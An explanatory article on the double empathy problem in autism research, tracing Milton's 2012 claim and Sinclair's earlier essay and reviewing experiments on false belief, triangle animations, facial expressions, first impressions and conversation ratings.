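# The double empathy problem: how autistic and non-autistic people misread each other

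## Autism, theory of mind and Milton's claim

The double empathy problem is a claim about why autistic and non-autistic people so often fail to understand each other. Damian Milton, an autistic British sociologist, published it in 2012. Psychologists had mostly attributed these failures to autistic people, who they thought lacked part of the ordinary ability to work out what others think and feel. Milton argued that non-autistic people also lack insight into autistic people, so the failure lies in the interaction rather than in one person. Experiments since then have given mixed results, and researchers still dispute both the older theory and the clarity of Milton's concept.

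Autism is a lifelong developmental condition. Westby and Coburn-Pierce (2025), in *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Primary Care*, report that about 1 in 31 children and 1 in 45 adults in the United States are autistic. No blood test or brain scan identifies autism. Clinicians observe the child, ask parents about the child's development, and compare what they learn with the criteria in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, a child must show persistent deficits in three areas: back-and-forth exchange with other people, non-verbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and making and keeping relationships. The child must also show at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour, which include insistence on sameness and unusually strong or weak reactions to sounds and textures. The association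 reworded the manual in 2022 to make clear that a diagnosis requires all three social deficits (Autism Speaks, *Autism diagnostic criteria*).

People who meet these criteria vary widely. Clinicians record one of three levels of support and note whether the person also has an intellectual or language impairment. The psychologist Francesca Happé writes in *Autism as a neurodevelopmental disorder of mind-reading* (2015) that about a fifth of autistic children have no functional spoken language. Milton was diagnosed at 36, some years after his son was diagnosed at two. Milton went on to an academic career, while his son, now an adult, needs a high level of support.

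The diagnostic criteria for autism include social communication difficulties because clinicians have described autism that way from the start. Milton, Waldock and Keates (2023), in *Autism and the ‘double empathy problem’*, trace this history from Hans Asperger's "machine-like" metaphor to the "triad of impairments" that Lorna Wing and Judith Gould described in 1979. Autistic people therefore have social difficulties by definition, since nobody gets the diagnosis without them. The definition leaves open where the difficulties come from. Although a failed conversation involves two people, the diagnostic manual records the failure as a difficulty of the autistic person alone.

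### The false-belief test and the deficit account

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, intend or feel. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) brought the phrase into autism research. It adapted a puppet play that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had devised for young children. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. To answer correctly, the child has to keep in mind both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is.

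Two further questions, about where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning, checked that the child had followed the story. Every child answered both correctly. Each child answered the belief question twice, in two versions of the story. Of 27 preschool children with neither autism nor Down's syndrome, 23 passed both times (85%), as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome (86%). Only 4 of the 20 autistic children did (20%), and the other 16 pointed to where the marble really was. The autistic children were about twelve years old on average and had a higher verbal mental age than the children with Down's syndrome, so a general delay in learning could not easily explain the result.

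Autistic children might still have failed the belief question simply because it was harder than the others. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, a later commentary, describes a control task that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990 and that autism researchers soon took up. Sally photographs the ball in its first place, Anne moves it, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. As in the belief task, a representation is out of date, but here it is a photograph rather than a belief. Autistic children who failed the belief question mostly got the photograph question right, which made it more likely that their difficulty was specific to understanding minds.

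Results like these led to what can be called the deficit account, the view that failures of understanding between autistic and non-autistic people come mainly from an impaired social ability in the autistic person. Happé defends a version of it and shows that it appealed to so many researchers because it gives a single explanation for symptoms that otherwise look unrelated. On this account, a child who does not recognize what a speaker means may take "Paint the child next to you" literally, and will struggle to tell a joke from a lie. A child who does not understand that other people have different thoughts has little reason to communicate at all.

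Happé also applies the idea to language learning. Toddlers usually learn a word by checking what the speaker is looking at. A child who doesn't check may attach the word to whatever they are looking at themselves. In a survey still under way when Happé reported it, 69% of 61 parents of autistic children said their child used words idiosyncratically, compared with 18% of 76 parents of non-autistic children. One child said "beer" for video, and another said "next week" for ice cream. The pattern fits the account, but it relies on parents' memories, and Happé did not yet have enough children with other developmental delays for comparison.

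Happé lists several known limits of the theory-of-mind account. Some autistic people pass false-belief tests. Happé answers that their eye movements suggest they still do not track beliefs automatically, and that many describe working out a social situation as like hard mental arithmetic. This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim from saying that autistic people lack an ability to saying that they use it slowly and with effort. Children with intellectual disabilities and deaf children of hearing parents also often fail these tests without having autistic people's social difficulties. A theory-of-mind deficit also does little to explain repetitive behaviour or intense interests.

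The researchers tested how well autistic children understood someone else, but not how well anyone understood the autistic children. That omission matters as much to the dispute that followed as what they did test. However, Sally is a doll, and her false belief follows from what she saw, whoever she is. The child does not have to read an unfamiliar face or tone of voice to infer it. Differences between two kinds of people are therefore less likely to explain a wrong answer here than a misunderstanding in a live conversation, unless the child and the experimenter who asked the question misunderstood each other.

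### Sinclair's foreigners

Some autistic writers had described the problem from the autistic side well before 2012. Jim Sinclair, a co-founder of the autistic-run Autism Network International, spoke to parents at a 1993 conference in Toronto and published the talk as an essay, *Don't Mourn for Us*. Sinclair (1993) argued that parents who say they cannot get through to their autistic child have tried to relate through their own understanding of normal children, and the child has not responded in any way they recognise. In Sinclair's view, this did not mean that the child was incapable of relating. The parents had assumed "a shared understanding of signals and meanings" that did not exist, much as if they had tried to have an intimate conversation with someone who did not know their language.

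Sinclair thought the gap went deeper than language, since autistic people are foreigners in every society. Sinclair's remedy was to stop assuming shared meaning, translate, and check that the translation was understood, as a considerate traveller would. Sinclair added that autistic people who learn to talk to non-autistic people already do this work. They spend their lives "making contact with alien beings", and are then told that they cannot relate to others.

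Sinclair put the symmetry bluntly: "Recognize that we are equally alien to each other". *Double Empathy On Stage* (2026), an account of a keynote lecture by Milton in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, quotes the sentence, dates it to 1993 and names Sinclair as an influence on Milton. The philosopher Ian Hacking later examined the same metaphor in *Humans, aliens & autism* and noticed that some autistic people call themselves aliens, while others say that non-autistic people seem alien to them.

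Sinclair's essay, written for parents, does not address whether autistic people share a system of signals with one another, which experiments could test. Two people without a common language fail to understand each other, but each gets on well with others who speak their own language. Autistic people might have no such shared language, and each might be foreign to every other autistic person as well.

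### Milton's paper

*On the Ontological Status of Autism* (Milton, 2012) is about five journal pages long and reports no data. Psychologists who test social understanding tend to assume that a situation has a definite meaning, fixed by norms, which a person either picks up or misses. Milton used sociology to reject this assumption. He drew on Harold Garfinkel, who studied how people keep everyday life orderly and intelligible to one another, and argued that the people in a situation construct its subtext as they go. If he is right, when an autistic person "misses the subtext", two people have failed to construct it together, rather than one person overlooking something that was already there.

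Milton defined the double empathy problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", meaning that give-and-take breaks down between two people whose make-up leads them to experience the social world differently. The breakdown grows with the distance between their "lifeworlds", a term from phenomenology for the world as a person lives in it, before any theorising. It can therefore happen between any two people, but the distance is often large between autistic and non-autistic people.

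Milton's point about perspective depends on another phenomenological term, the "natural attitude", which means the everyday confidence that the world is as it seems and that others see it much the same way. Non-autistic people can usually keep that confidence, because most of the people they meet confirm it. An encounter with an autistic person breaches it. Autistic people experience such breaches daily, and Milton says they often find them traumatic.

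The problem is "double" because both people have it, though Milton did not mean that they have it equally. He called the disjuncture more severe for the non-autistic person because it is unusual for them. He seems to mean that it shocks them more, since in his account the lasting harm falls on the autistic person. To explain that harm, he drew on Henri Tajfel and John Turner's work on conflict between groups, arguing that people who regard their own way of interacting as normal and correct can denigrate those who differ. A label such as "lacks empathy" then places the fault in the other person. Whoever applies the label can return to the natural attitude with no responsibility for what went wrong, while the breach stays open for the person labelled. That person may come to believe the label, a point for which Milton cited Howard Becker's *Outsiders*, the classic study of how labels shape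 the people who bear them.

Milton was equally critical of what passes for empathy among non-autistic people. He wrote that standard psychology uses the word for their ability to assume that they understand what others think and why they act. This assumption is "often wildly inaccurate" when applied to an autistic person, who may feel it as an invasion, especially when the supposed empathiser ignores their protests.

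Milton accepted part of the older view, that autistic people often lack insight into non-autistic perceptions and culture, for biological as well as social reasons. But he suggested that many autistic people have learned more about non-autistic society than non-autistic people have learned about them, perhaps because they need to in order to survive in it. Non-autistic people have no such need unless they are close to an autistic person. The suggestion is plausible, and many other minorities could say something similar, but Milton offered no measurements to support it. He also did not distinguish knowing a society's rules from knowing what a particular person is feeling. Someone can learn the rules well through long and painful study and still misjudge another person's feelings.

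Milton, Waldock and Keates trace the idea to Milton's years as a self-described outsider, when he read Erving Goffman on stigma and Thomas Nagel on what it is like to be a bat. He first used the term in a group for parents, before his own diagnosis, to persuade them that communication runs both ways. Critics later complained that the concept was vague and had too little data behind it. In a keynote that Thinking Person's Guide to Autism describes, Milton answered that it came from sociological theory, not psychological science, and agreed that it needed refining. Experimenters who wanted to test it had to decide for themselves what to measure.

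### Which kind of empathy?

Milton and colleagues' first difficulty was the word "empathy", which they separate into two meanings. Cognitive empathy is the ability to infer what someone thinks or feels and predict what they will do, and is close to theory of mind. Affective empathy is an emotional response to what the other person feels. A person can have one without the other, as when a skilled fraudster reads a victim accurately but feels nothing for them, or a devoted friend feels a great deal but guesses wrong. Baron-Cohen holds that autistic people have difficulty with cognitive empathy but can feel for others once they know what is going on.

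Milton's 2012 paper covers both kinds of empathy, warmth towards others and accurate understanding of them, with different consequences for each. Milton and colleagues expect autistic people to be more likely to have "feelings of empathy" with one another and with people close to them, which is an expectation about warmth. They also cite Tajfel's finding that people respond with more empathy to members of their own group. This could produce warmth between autistic people even if they read each other's minds no better than a stranger would. Studies therefore need to measure how much people enjoyed a conversation or felt at ease separately from how accurately they understood each other.

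### Three predictions

Researchers studying how accurately people read each other have mostly tested what can be called the mismatch account. On this account, misreadings come mainly from a difference between the two people, so they should decrease when both have the same neurotype (a broad kind of neurological make-up, here autistic or non-autistic). *Should We Continue to Tell Autistic People that Their Brains are Different?* summarizes the reasoning. Autistic people often read non-autistic faces poorly, non-autistic people struggle to read autistic mental states, and autistic people often report understanding one another well, so the difficulty looks like one of communication in both directions. Three predictions follow from the mismatch account.

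1. Non-autistic people misread autistic people, more than they misread one another.
2. Autistic people read one another better than they read non-autistic people.
3. Mixed pairs, with one autistic and one non-autistic person, do worse than both kinds of same-neurotype pair.

People have a same-group advantage if they read others of their own neurotype more accurately than those of the other. The first two predictions are that autistic and non-autistic people each have this advantage.

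The table gives invented percentages of correct answers for each combination of autistic or non-autistic observer (the person reading) and target (the person being read). Each account starts from 80%. The deficit account subtracts 20 points whenever the observer is autistic, and the mismatch account subtracts 20 points whenever one person is autistic and the other is not. If both accounts are partly right, both penalties apply, here 10 points for an autistic observer and 20 for a mismatch.

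| | Non-autistic target | Autistic target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic observer | Deficit 80; mismatch 80; both partly right 80 | Deficit 80; mismatch 60; both partly right 60 |
| Autistic observer | Deficit 60; mismatch 60; both partly right 50 | Deficit 60; mismatch 80; both partly right 70 |

Every account predicts that autistic observers will score poorly when they read non-autistic targets. Much of the older research compared how well autistic and non-autistic people read non-autistic targets, and no number of such studies could distinguish between the accounts. Testing how well both groups read autistic targets can, but few researchers had done this before 2012.

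Milton and colleagues emphasize the upper right cell. If the deficit lay only in autistic people, they argue, non-autistic people would understand them without trouble, and nobody would need all the conferences and books that try to explain the "enigma" of autism. This argument works against an account that limits the deficit to how autistic people read others. It is weaker against one that adds that autistic people's faces and gestures may be harder for anyone to read, including other autistic people. If they are, the first prediction would hold even without a mismatch.

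The second prediction can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose the baseline score is 80, a mismatch between observer and target lowers it by 20 points, and autistic targets are harder for everyone to read, which also lowers it by 20. Autistic observers would then score 60 with both kinds of target, showing no same-group advantage even though the mismatch effect was real.

Comparing the two diagonals of the table gets around both problems. Suppose the penalties for an autistic observer (*d*), an autistic target (*t*) and a mismatch (*m*) simply add up. Subtracting the sum of the two mixed cells from the sum of the two same-neurotype cells then cancels *d* and *t* and leaves 2*m*. In the table, this difference is 0 for the deficit account and 40 for the other two patterns. Statisticians call it an interaction between observer and target, and an experiment needs all four cells to estimate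 it.

The third prediction holds only if the mismatch is large enough. Averaged over both directions, a mixed pair scores below a pair of autistic people only if *m* is more than half the sum of *d* and *t*. With a deficit of 30 points, a mismatch of 10 and no target effect, autistic pairs would average 50 and mixed pairs 55, so the prediction would fail despite the mismatch.

If autistic people have had to study the non-autistic majority all their lives, as Milton remarked, practice should raise their scores in the lower left cell. They should then read non-autistic people better than non-autistic people read them, which the deficit account does not predict. But the same practice would narrow the gap between how well autistic people read the majority and how well they read one another, and the second prediction is that researchers will find that gap. Many autistic people grow up with few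 or no other autistic people around them, so they may have had far less practice reading autistic people than non-autistic people.

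## The triangle experiment on reading intentions from movement

Psychologists have long tested theory of mind with films of moving triangles. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944 that viewers readily attribute mental states to the shapes. In the version most common in autism research, one triangle appears to coax or mock the other, and autistic viewers on average give less fitting descriptions of the action. But a non-autistic graphic artist designed those films, so the results fit both the deficit account and the mismatch account.

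Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Takes Two*, asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make the films themselves, then showed each group the films made by both groups.

### Making and rating the films

Each maker moved a large red triangle and a small blue one across a table top by sliding magnets underneath it, while a camera filmed from above. The makers acted out four words: coaxing, mocking, seducing and surprising. For each word, the maker had a minute to think, described a plan aloud, and then performed it in about half a minute. The researchers edited the films to show only the triangles. In a follow-up check, other non-autistic people understood the spoken plans of autistic and non-autistic makers equally well, so if one group's films were harder to read, the cause was probably the movement rather than the plan.

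The two groups' films did differ in jerk, which is how fast acceleration changes. A driver who stamps on the brake produces more jerk than one who presses it gradually. The autistic makers' triangles moved with more jerk than the non-autistic makers' (p = .035), though their average speed and acceleration were about the same. Some of the same researchers had earlier found more jerk in autistic adults' simple arm movements.

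Several months later, 22 autistic and 24 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ watched 48 films, six from each group of makers for each word. Nobody saw a film they had made. After each film they rated, from 1 to 50, how strongly it depicted each of the four words. The accuracy score was the rating for the right word minus the average rating for the three wrong ones.

Suppose the maker meant coaxing, and an observer gives 30 to coaxing, 22 to seducing, 14 to mocking and 12 to surprising. The three wrong words average 16, so the score is 30 minus 16, or 14. Another observer thinks the film shows seducing and gives 34 to seducing, 20 to coaxing, 14 to mocking and 12 to surprising. The wrong words average 20, so the score is 0. The highest possible score is 49.

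### One combination stood out

Averaged over all observers, films by non-autistic people scored 7.14 and films by autistic people 5.45. Both figures are far below 49, so everyone found the films hard. Non-autistic observers read their own group's films better, by 0.66 of a standard deviation. Autistic observers did about equally well with both (a difference of 0.14, which chance could easily produce). The means and confidence intervals that Edey and colleagues published imply roughly these averages:

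| | Films by non-autistic people | Films by autistic people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic observers | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| Autistic observers | 5.9 | 5.4 |

Non-autistic people therefore misread autistic people more than they misread one another, as the mismatch account predicts. But autistic people did not read one another better than they read non-autistic people, and the mixed combinations averaged 5.7, slightly above the 5.4 for autistic people watching autistic people's films.

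The two diagonals of the table differ by 2.4 points. If the penalties add up, that implies a penalty of about 1.2 points when observer and film-maker are mismatched, and one of about 1.7 points for films by autistic people, whoever watches them. Autistic observers may therefore have gained something from watching films by other autistic people, but lost it because those films were harder to read.

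That interpretation depends on a fragile result. The interaction between observer and maker had a p value of .048, just under the usual cut-off of .05. Its 95% confidence interval runs from barely above zero to nearly 5 points, so the mismatch effect could be large or almost nothing. The researchers also averaged each observer's scores over the films before testing the interaction. This accounts for differences between observers but not for chance differences between films, and another six films per word might have been easier or harder to read.

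Edey and colleagues suggested that a non-autistic clinician who cannot read someone's movements during a diagnostic assessment may conclude that the person expresses little. This is a reasonable worry, though clinicians can also use the person's words and face, which the observers of the triangles could not.

### The explanation from similar movement

Edey and colleagues argue that it matters who moved the triangles because people have more experience of their own movements than of anyone else's. From infancy, people see and feel their own limbs move as they learn to control them, and this shapes what they expect a movement to look like. They also learn which movements go with which states of mind, for instance that fast, accelerating movement often goes with anger. When they watch someone else, they compare what they see with these expectations. The comparison works well if the other person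 moves as they do. If not, they may read a state of mind into an ordinary movement or fail to notice a meaningful one.

*Mismatching Expressions* (Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings that fit this explanation. In a 2017 experiment by Edey's group, people who usually walk fast rated other people's fast movements as less angry than slow walkers did. The second finding is that, among autistic adults, those who moved most jerkily were less likely to see very smooth animations as natural.

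In this explanation, diagnosis matters only to the extent that it goes with a way of moving. If autistic people move like one another, they should read one another well. If each has an individual way of moving, they should find other autistic people as hard to read as anybody else. Edey and colleagues suspected the latter, which would make autistic people like Sinclair's foreigners, who share no language with one another. In the study's data, jerk tended to vary more across each autistic maker's films than across each non-autistic maker's, but the difference was not significant (p = .062).

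They also suggested that autistic observers may have learned both ways of moving, their own from moving that way themselves and the majority's from a lifetime of watching it. This would explain why autistic observers did equally well with both kinds of film, but it fits less well with their low scores. They averaged 5.9, while someone fluent in non-autistic movement should have come close to the 8.4 that non-autistic observers reached with non-autistic films. Autistic observers may still be partly fluent in non-autistic movement.

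### Later tests with triangles

The 2016 experiment did not compare observers' own movements with the films they watched, so it could not show that similarity was what helped. *Observer-Agent Kinematic Similarity Facilitates Action Intention Decoding* (2020) reported a link between similarity and accuracy for people watching another person's actions. Schuster, Fraser and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution*, then looked for this link in triangle films. They recruited 51 members of the public to animate triangles on a touch screen and 37 others to rate the films and make their own. Observers were more accurate when a film's jerk was close to the jerk in their own version of the same word, but the jerk of the film itself seemed to matter more. A film of a mental state scored about 1.0 point lower for each standard deviation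 of extra jerk, while the estimated drop for dissimilarity was about 0.4. Observers in general found jerky films of mental states harder to read, which suggests that the difficulty came from the films themselves as well as from a mismatch between animator and observer.

Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) reported the closest repeat of the original experiment in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*. They registered their predictions in advance and tested 49 adults in Britain and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic. The participants animated three words about mental states (arguing, surprising, teasing) and three about actions (following, searching, dancing). Some months later they rated 144 films on scales from 0 to 100.

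In Britain, non-autistic observers scored about 7 points lower on autistic people's mental-state films than on those made by non-autistic people. Given the model, there was a 95% probability that the true difference lay between 15.6 points lower and 1.4 points higher (the 95% credible interval). In a further analysis that added the action films, the gap was 8.6 points and the interval excluded zero. Schuster and colleagues call this a replication, and for non-autistic observers it largely is. But autistic observers also tended to score lower on autistic people's films, by about 4 points with a wide interval, and the model showed no interaction between observer and maker. These results fit the possibility that autistic people's films were harder for everyone, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest mismatch effect.

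The gap was also similar for following, searching and dancing, so it was not specific to reading minds. Average jerk is a poor explanation for the gap, because autistic and non-autistic makers did not differ in it. However, British autistic makers differed more from one another in jerk than British non-autistic makers did, and British observers of both neurotypes did somewhat better with films whose jerk was close to their own. These results support the idea of individual ways of moving better than that of a common autistic way.

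In Japan, however, non-autistic observers read both groups' films equally well, with an estimated gap of 0.2 points, and similarity in jerk made no difference. Autistic adults in Japan were more accurate than either British group. British autistic observers also did better with films by Japanese autistic people than with films by British autistic people, which would be odd if a shared culture made movements readable. Schuster and colleagues suggest that the Japanese autistic makers may have been masking, or imitating the movements they expected non-autistic people to use. They also suggest that familiarity with anime and other animated characters may have helped Japanese observers with this task, but they tested neither idea.

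### Predicting what a hand will do

Some researchers have tested how people predict real human actions rather than the movements of triangles. According to research reviewed in *Measuring the prediction of observed actions using an occlusion paradigm* (2022), autistic people look ahead to the goal of an action much as non-autistic people do, although seeing the same action repeatedly has less effect on where autistic people look.

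Montobbio, Cavallo and colleagues, in *Intersecting kinematic encoding and readout of intention in autism* (2022), gave children a harder task. They showed 35 autistic and 35 non-autistic children, aged 8 to 13, films of a hand reaching for a bottle. Each film stopped when the hand touched the bottle, and the child had to say whether the person meant to pour from it or move it. Autistic children had made half of the movements and non-autistic children the other half. On average, only the non-autistic observers did better than chance. Whether the hand belonged to an autistic or a non-autistic child made no significant difference. Average accuracy therefore fits the deficit account better than the mismatch account.

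The researchers then fitted a statistical model to measurements such as wrist height and grip opening. The model could distinguish pouring from placing in more than 90% of the autistic children's movements and more than 95% of the non-autistic children's. Both groups' movements therefore contained information about intention, though partly in different features. The researchers fitted a second model to each observer's answers to find out which features had influenced those answers.

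Among observers whose answers followed the movement at all, each group relied on the informative features when watching its own group but not when watching the other. But the autistic observers often drew the wrong conclusion from what they picked up in both groups' movements, as if they had noticed a high wrist but taken it as a sign of pouring when it meant placing. Montobbio and colleagues conclude that the children's difficulty came partly from the mismatch and partly from the autistic observers themselves. The evidence that the mismatch affected autistic observers is thin, since it comes from five autistic children watching non-autistic hands and nine watching autistic ones.

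### Facial expressions

Autistic people also find other autistic people's faces harder to read. In *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions*, Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015) photographed 15 autistic and 12 non-autistic adults posing happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, anger and disgust. Fourteen autistic and 13 non-autistic observers saw each face for 0.8 seconds and chose one of the six emotions. They identified the emotion correctly about 51% of the time for autistic faces and 54% for non-autistic ones, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The gap is small but statistically significant, and it did not depend on whether the observer was autistic.

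If mismatch were the whole explanation, autistic observers should have found autistic faces easier to read. Brewer and colleagues infer that autistic people's expressions are idiosyncratic, differing from non-autistic expressions but not in a way that autistic people share. A small comparison within the study is consistent with this. Six autistic observers happened to see photographs of themselves, and they recognised 63% of their own expressions but only 50% of other autistic people's. Four non-autistic observers showed a similar tendency. If similar movement makes expressions easier to read, people should recognise their own expressions most easily, but some of these observers may have remembered making the face.

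To test whether autistic people were not trying to communicate, or could not feel what their faces were doing, the researchers had everyone pose emotions in three ways: without further instruction, so that an experimenter could guess the emotion, and while watching themselves on a screen. Recognition rose from 49% in the first condition to 54% with the experimenter and 53% with the screen, but autistic people gained no more than non-autistic people did. The researchers could not separate the effects of autism from those of alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings that is common among autistic people and may itself affect expressions.

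Keating and colleagues measured such differences with facial motion capture. They recorded almost 5,000 expressions from 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults and transferred them to a standard face, so that face shape would not affect the comparison. On average, autistic people used the mouth more and the eyebrows less to show anger, and their smiles were smaller and did not reach the eyes. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for alexithymia, which suggests that each group may have trouble reading the other's expressions because the two groups show emotions differently.

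These average differences allow for much individual variation, so they do not contradict Brewer and colleagues. They also do not show that autistic people understand the supposed language when they see it on someone else's face. The study also found that non-autistic people recognised emotions better if their own expressions while speaking were more consistent, but nothing about autistic people's expressions predicted how well they recognised emotions. If people read faces by comparing them with their own expressions, the link should have appeared in both groups.

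### Reactions to a joke or a compliment

*How easy is it to read the minds of people with autism* (Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues, 2016) used reactions to real events rather than deliberate performances such as posed faces and triangle movements. According to *Social interaction is a two-way street*, Hansen's (2016) summary for the Hussman Institute for Autism, the researchers filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic people as someone kept them waiting, told them a story, told them a joke or gave them a compliment. Thirty non-autistic observers watched the films without sound and chose which of the four events had just happened. They identified the wait, the story and the compliment more accurately when watching non-autistic people, and the joke equally well in both groups.

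New observers rated autistic and non-autistic people's reactions as similarly expressive, except after the compliment, when autistic people seemed slightly less expressive. A third set of observers described the films in their own words and mentioned inner states such as nervousness more often for autistic people. Sheppard and colleagues took this as a sign that the observers were working harder to make sense of ambiguous reactions.

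All the observers were non-autistic, so the experiment supports the claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people but cannot show whether autistic people would have done better. The scoring also assumes that the same event produces much the same feeling in everyone. An autistic person who dislikes compliments may look uncomfortable when given one, and an observer who correctly sees the discomfort may then pick the wrong event. Hansen notes that an earlier study found autistic people's emotions easier to identify when it brought them out by reminding people of events in their own lives. Studies of empathic accuracy avoid the scoring problem by checking guesses against what the filmed person reported thinking or feeling.

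Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson (2023) later surveyed 139 autistic and 209 non-autistic adults online for *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, asking them to rate how well they read autistic and non-autistic people. Each group believed it read its own members better, by 0.54 of a standard deviation among autistic people and 0.69 among non-autistic people. Autistic people rated their ability to read other autistic people at least as highly as non-autistic people rated theirs. Both groups gave the same pattern of answers about how well other people read them.

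The mismatch account predicts these answers, but those from autistic people conflict with the results for triangles and posed faces. Perhaps the tasks leave out what autistic people rely on to understand each other, such as conversation, shared interests and time. Sheppard and colleagues themselves doubt that short tests without social context are a good guide to real encounters. Or people may overestimate how well they read someone they feel at ease with. The survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it did not test how well respondents read other people.

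## First impressions, family misunderstandings and judgements of honesty

Observers in the experiments on triangles and faces only had to say what someone meant or felt. In ordinary life people also decide whether they like a stranger, want to talk to them and believe them. These judgements can go wrong through misreading, which is a false belief about what someone thinks, feels or intends. They can also go wrong through prejudice, an unfavourable judgement that the person's conduct does not justify, whether it comes from a diagnosis or an unusual manner. Misreading can feed prejudice, as when a listener takes a flat voice for boredom and decides that the speaker is cold. But someone may also understand an awkward stranger correctly and still not want to sit next to them.

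### First impressions from a few seconds

*Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism* (Sasson, Faso and colleagues, 2017) combined three studies by separate research groups. In the first, 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults recorded a one-minute mock audition for a television show. The researchers prepared a ten-second clip from near the start of each recording in five forms: video with sound, silent video, sound alone, a still image and a written transcript. Without any mention of autism, 214 students each judged all 40 people in only one of these forms. They rated six traits, including awkwardness, likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness, and said how willing they would be to live near, sit next to, talk to and spend free time with each person.

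Students' first impressions of autistic speakers averaged 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.76 for non-autistic speakers. The gap was largest for awkwardness, at almost three standard deviations, but the students also found autistic speakers less likeable and were less willing to talk to them. They did not find autistic speakers less trustworthy or clearly less intelligent.

Students rated autistic speakers less favourably even from a still image, and adding movement and voice did not widen the gap. Autistic speakers averaged 1.36 on video with sound, 1.50 on sound alone and 1.59 in transcript, where the difference between the groups was not significant. Sasson and colleagues conclude that the speakers' style, rather than what they said, put people off. Part of the gap arose because students found non-autistic speakers more likeable on silent video than in transcript.

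The transcript result is weaker than it may sound because ten seconds of an audition contain perhaps 25 words, which reveal little about how someone converses. A gap of 0.29 standard deviations also remained, and 20 speakers per group are too few to distinguish that from zero. Children may also react to the words themselves. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself*, a paper on children's conversation, describes an experiment in which non-autistic children aged six to nine were less keen to befriend autistic children than non-autistic ones, whether they watched silent video, heard the voice or had only the transcribed speech.

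The other two studies found the penalty in different settings. In one, an experimenter wore camera glasses while chatting with 12 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults, and 37 students rated ten still frames of each person they judged. Autistic people's ratings started lower and stayed lower across all ten frames, so a single unflattering photograph cannot explain them. In the other, 98 adults watched two-to-four-second clips of 14 boys aged about twelve. They judged the seven autistic boys more awkward and less likely to have many friends. A group of 33 adolescents also thought the autistic boys would get along less well with others. Sasson and colleagues point out that seeing ten photographs of someone is not the same as getting to know them, so these ratings might still improve with acquaintance.

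The raters did not know who was autistic, so they were probably reacting to how people looked and sounded rather than applying a stereotype of autism. It is less clear that the reaction came from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, because the study had no autistic raters, who might also have rated the same speakers poorly.

### Being hard to read and being disliked

In *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019) used Sheppard and colleagues' films of people hearing a joke or receiving a compliment to examine whether dislike is connected with misreading. They gave each filmed person a readability score based on how often earlier observers had guessed the right event from each of the 40 films. Then 31 new observers watched the films and rated each person on nine scales, including likeability, trustworthiness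 and empathy. Another 30 observers did the same, but knew which event each person was reacting to.

People who were easier to read received better ratings. The correlation was 0.58 in the first group of observers and 0.63 in the second. These figures exclude the films of people kept waiting, which observers had identified much more easily than the rest. Autistic people scored lower on both readability and ratings, which alone would produce some correlation. With diagnosis held constant, the correlations fell to 0.45 and 0.52, so the link also held among people of the same neurotype. However, these estimates are imprecise because they come from only 30 filmed people.

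The two scores came from different observers, which is an advantage of the design. *The relationship between autistic traits, expressiveness, readability and social perceptions* points out a weakness in an earlier study of readability and liking, which had asked observers how well they thought they had read someone. Observers may overestimate how well they read people they like, but that cannot produce a correlation when one group guesses and another rates.

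Alkhaldi and colleagues consider several explanations. Understanding another person may be rewarding, so observers warm to people they find easy to read. Observers may also see being hard to read as a character flaw and distrust people they cannot understand. People may make less effort to understand someone they already dislike. Finally, unusual behaviour may make a person both harder to read and less appealing. The results from the first 31 observers support this last explanation. Nobody had asked them to guess what was happening, so they were unlikely to notice that they were misreading anyone. If unusual behaviour is the common cause, teaching people to read autistic reactions more accurately would not necessarily make them like autistic people more.

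Autistic people also benefited less when observers knew the context. Observers who did not know that the experimenter was ignoring the person in the waiting films rated autistic and non-autistic people equally badly, while those who knew rated the non-autistic people higher. The informed observers may have made allowances only for the kind of annoyance they expected to see.

### Watching other people's conversations

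Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023), in *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, showed 102 non-autistic students five-minute conversations between men who did not know each other. The men formed 14 non-autistic, 16 autistic and 13 mixed pairs. Each student watched only one kind of pair and did not know anyone's diagnosis. The table gives some of the students' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 8.

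| | Non-autistic pairs | Mixed pairs | Autistic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the observer enjoyed the conversation | 4.83 | 3.90 | 4.17 |
| How smooth it was | 5.13 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| How much the men told each other about themselves | 5.32 | 4.50 | 4.74 |

Mixed pairs were lowest on all three, as the mismatch account predicts. Observers reliably rated them below non-autistic pairs, but the differences between mixed and autistic pairs could all be due to chance. Comparing same-neurotype pairs with mixed ones gives clear evidence of a mismatch effect in only one rating, how much each man disclosed. Observers thought non-autistic men opened up less to autistic partners than to non-autistic ones, while autistic men, if anything, opened up more to autistic partners. The word "detect" in the paper's title is therefore somewhat too strong.

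Jones and colleagues also compared the observers' ratings with the men's ratings of their own conversations. Observers could tell to some extent which conversations had felt smooth or awkward to the men, but not which ones the men had enjoyed, so a conversation that looks stiff may still be pleasant for the people having it.

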